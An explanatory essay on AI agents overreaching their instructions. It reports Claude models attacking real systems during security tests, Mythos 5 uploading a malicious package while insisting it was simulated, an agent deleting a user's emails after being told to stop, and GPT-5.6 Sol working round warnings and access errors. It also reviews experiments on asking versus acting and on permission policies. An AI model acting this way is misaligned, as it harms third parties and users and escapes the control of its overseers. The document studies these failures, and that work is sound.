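Anthropic reviewed its security tests after the Hugging Face incident and found that Claude models had broken into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

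The prompt didn't specify which systems Claude could attack. The statement "You have no internet access" describes the situation but doesn't forbid anything. A person who was told this and then found a working connection might decide it was a mistake and leave it alone, or might decide that everything on the other end was part of the exercise. Anthropic at first thought that Claude had, arguably reasonably, drawn the second conclusion, and that a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

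After a longer investigation, which also uncovered a fourth incident, Anthropic judged the models more harshly, concluding that they had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope because it had the same name as the fictional one. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

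Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while insisting that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The ambiguity therefore seems to have misled Opus 4.7, whereas for Mythos 5 it looks more like an excuse. The comparison is imperfect because the clues for Opus 4.7 were about authorisation, while those for Mythos 5 were about whether the target was real.

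### When the agent broke a stated limit

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise whose instructions did specify which systems were in scope, but which could only be solved by going outside them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may exaggerate what they would do to a real target. Still, none of these models could have taken silence as permission, because the instructions specified the scope.

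The task, as well as the model, probably contributed to the contrast with Astra's 2 in 500. Anthropic's exercise could not be solved within the rules. AISI noticed something similar in its own incident, where errors in some prompts led agents to believe they had to leave the intended scope to succeed. But some agents overreached even in runs where they had everything they needed.

Agents have also broken stated limits outside testing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. If the filing company's assistant behaved like this, adding a rule about deletion to the handbook wouldn't help much, and the company would have to take away the assistant's ability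 to delete.

### When an agent may act without asking

Users can't list everything they don't want, so an agent needs some test for acting on an incomplete instruction. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a "look-or-ask" standard based on the linguistic theory of presupposition, which studies what a sentence takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that there is exactly one such reservation. Under the standard, an agent may act only if every claim behind the request meets one of these conditions:

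- the agent has seen that the claim is true;
- the agent has asked, and the user has settled the question;
- the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

GPT-5.6 Sol met none of them when it cleaned up the wrong virtual machines. The user assumed the model could find machines 1, 2 and 3. When its search failed, the model should have looked elsewhere or asked.

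The standard is less useful for actions that nobody requested, such as borrowing credentials. It could be extended to include the claim that the user would allow the action, but the agent can rarely confirm that by searching, so it would usually have to ask the user.

Zhao and colleagues tested agents on 16 tasks like the flight cancellation, each with an action that couldn't be undone. They varied what each agent's search returned and measured how often the agent acted. The table compares 36 earlier agents with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

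| Matching records | What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newer models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Only the first record | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked, but many acted anyway. The newer models always opened the second record when a count revealed it, and then never acted. When nothing pointed to a second record, they acted almost as often as when there was only one.

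Training can't fix that last case. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can't tell from anything it can read whether one record matches or two do, it must act without asking equally often in both situations. Making it more cautious would only make it ask more often in both.

A better search tool can stop agents from changing the wrong customer's account. In a simulated shop, researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two newer models did so in about a fifth. A version of the lookup that returned no account until the user gave a matching street address eliminated these errors. With it, the agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as without the second customer (66.0%).

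Agents made little use of the option to act first and tell the user afterwards. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted when a count showed two records, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases.

### What asking costs

Zhao and colleagues also added a line to the prompt limiting agents to what the user's words authorised. With this line, the earlier agents acted 9% of the time, down from 54%, when a search displayed one record but gave a total of two. But most of them also became over 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one record and no reason to hesitate. OpenAI treats unnecessary requests for confirmation as a fault, and in one of its tests they count as avoiding the task.

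Asking for permission also protects users only if they read the request and sometimes refuse. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the cases an AI reviewer referred to them. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

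The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those with an AI reviewer. The difference from those who judged every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from those with an AI reviewer was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did little because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent 199 unrequested actions back to them for approval, and they approved 133.

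Consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them, can't fully explain these approvals, although researchers often blame it for such behaviour. People with rules saw about 11 requests each, while those who judged every action saw 18 and approved fewer of the unrequested actions. Having written rules may have made people feel safer, but the experiment didn't test this. The rules also didn't reliably save time, because writing them took time.

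Some of the unrequested actions were also welcome. Of the people who judged every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet. An assistant that took silence as permission would have done both, even though most of them wanted to keep the timesheet. Their real preferences may be stronger, since the files and money were imaginary and the session took about 11 minutes.

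### Do missing examples explain the overreach?

If gaps in training data cause overreach, agents should behave worst in situations their training left out, and adding examples of those situations should help. Kutasov and colleagues reached this conclusion about the Claude 4 models, whose safety data rarely involved tools. Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training. The bias did not become more common as reward-based training went on, which suggests that the training wasn't directly teaching it. Adding more alignment tasks to that training reduced the bias on a separate test. Both of these results are consistent with a gap in the data, but they are as indirect as the evidence about Claude 4.

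OpenAI suspects a different cause for the increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, namely the newer model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff use widely. The company also saw more overreach when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, told the model to keep going. A model could learn this persistence if training rewards it for finishing tasks and does not penalise side effects. Persistence also explains more easily than missing examples why Sol looked for a way round 64% of the warnings and access errors it met, since those limits were plainly visible.

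Longer reasoning doesn't always lead to overreach. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of the open model gpt-oss-120b from low to high, it opened the second record more than 90% of the time, up from less than 10%. It then acted in under 5% of the cases with two records. A persistent model can use its extra effort to check what the user meant or to get past an obstacle, and its training presumably affects which it does.

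Vague instructions also contribute, since changing the stated scope cut Astra's attacks from 12% to 0.4%. But this doesn't explain why Astra sometimes attacked when the instructions didn't say whether attacks were allowed. Its training may have included no relevant examples, or may have rewarded it for completing tasks in unusual ways. Both explanations can also apply at once. A gap in the data may leave a model with no firm tendency to take or avoid an action, and pressure to finish the task may then make it more likely to act.

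Some people doubt that the security incidents need a special explanation. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*). The software developer Simon Willison likewise found the AISI incident unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters described in the institute's technical report (quoted in Willison (2026)). Their objection is reasonable for tests that ask for an attack, but it doesn't apply to the case of the user who wanted three particular virtual machines deleted.

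Records of deployed systems can show how often agents overreach and whether a new version does so more or less than the last. They also show that silence can't fully explain the overreach, because agents sometimes break stated limits. Each new version changes the data, the rewards and often the system prompt at once, so the records can't identify which part of training is responsible. Even OpenAI's matched comparison of Sol and Astra doesn't isolate the effect of training, because each model ran with its own system prompt.

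A model's written reasoning can't establish what the model assumed. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI's statement that its models assume actions are allowed rests largely on the same kind of evidence. A model that writes "the user didn't say I couldn't" may be following the liberty rule, under which anything not prohibited is permitted, or it may be justifying something it was going to do anyway.

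To separate the effects of missing examples and pressure to finish the task, researchers would need to train copies of one model that differ in only one respect: whether their training included examples of agents asking about a useful action that their instructions didn't mention. They could then test each copy with and without a prompt that stresses finishing the task. If missing examples were the main cause of overreach, the extra training should reduce it in both conditions. If pressure to finish were the main cause, the prompt should have a larger effect than the training.

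Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, which suggests that it isn't specific to one company's training. Those developers train on much of the same public text and all reward their models for completing tasks, so either the text or the rewards could explain the pattern.
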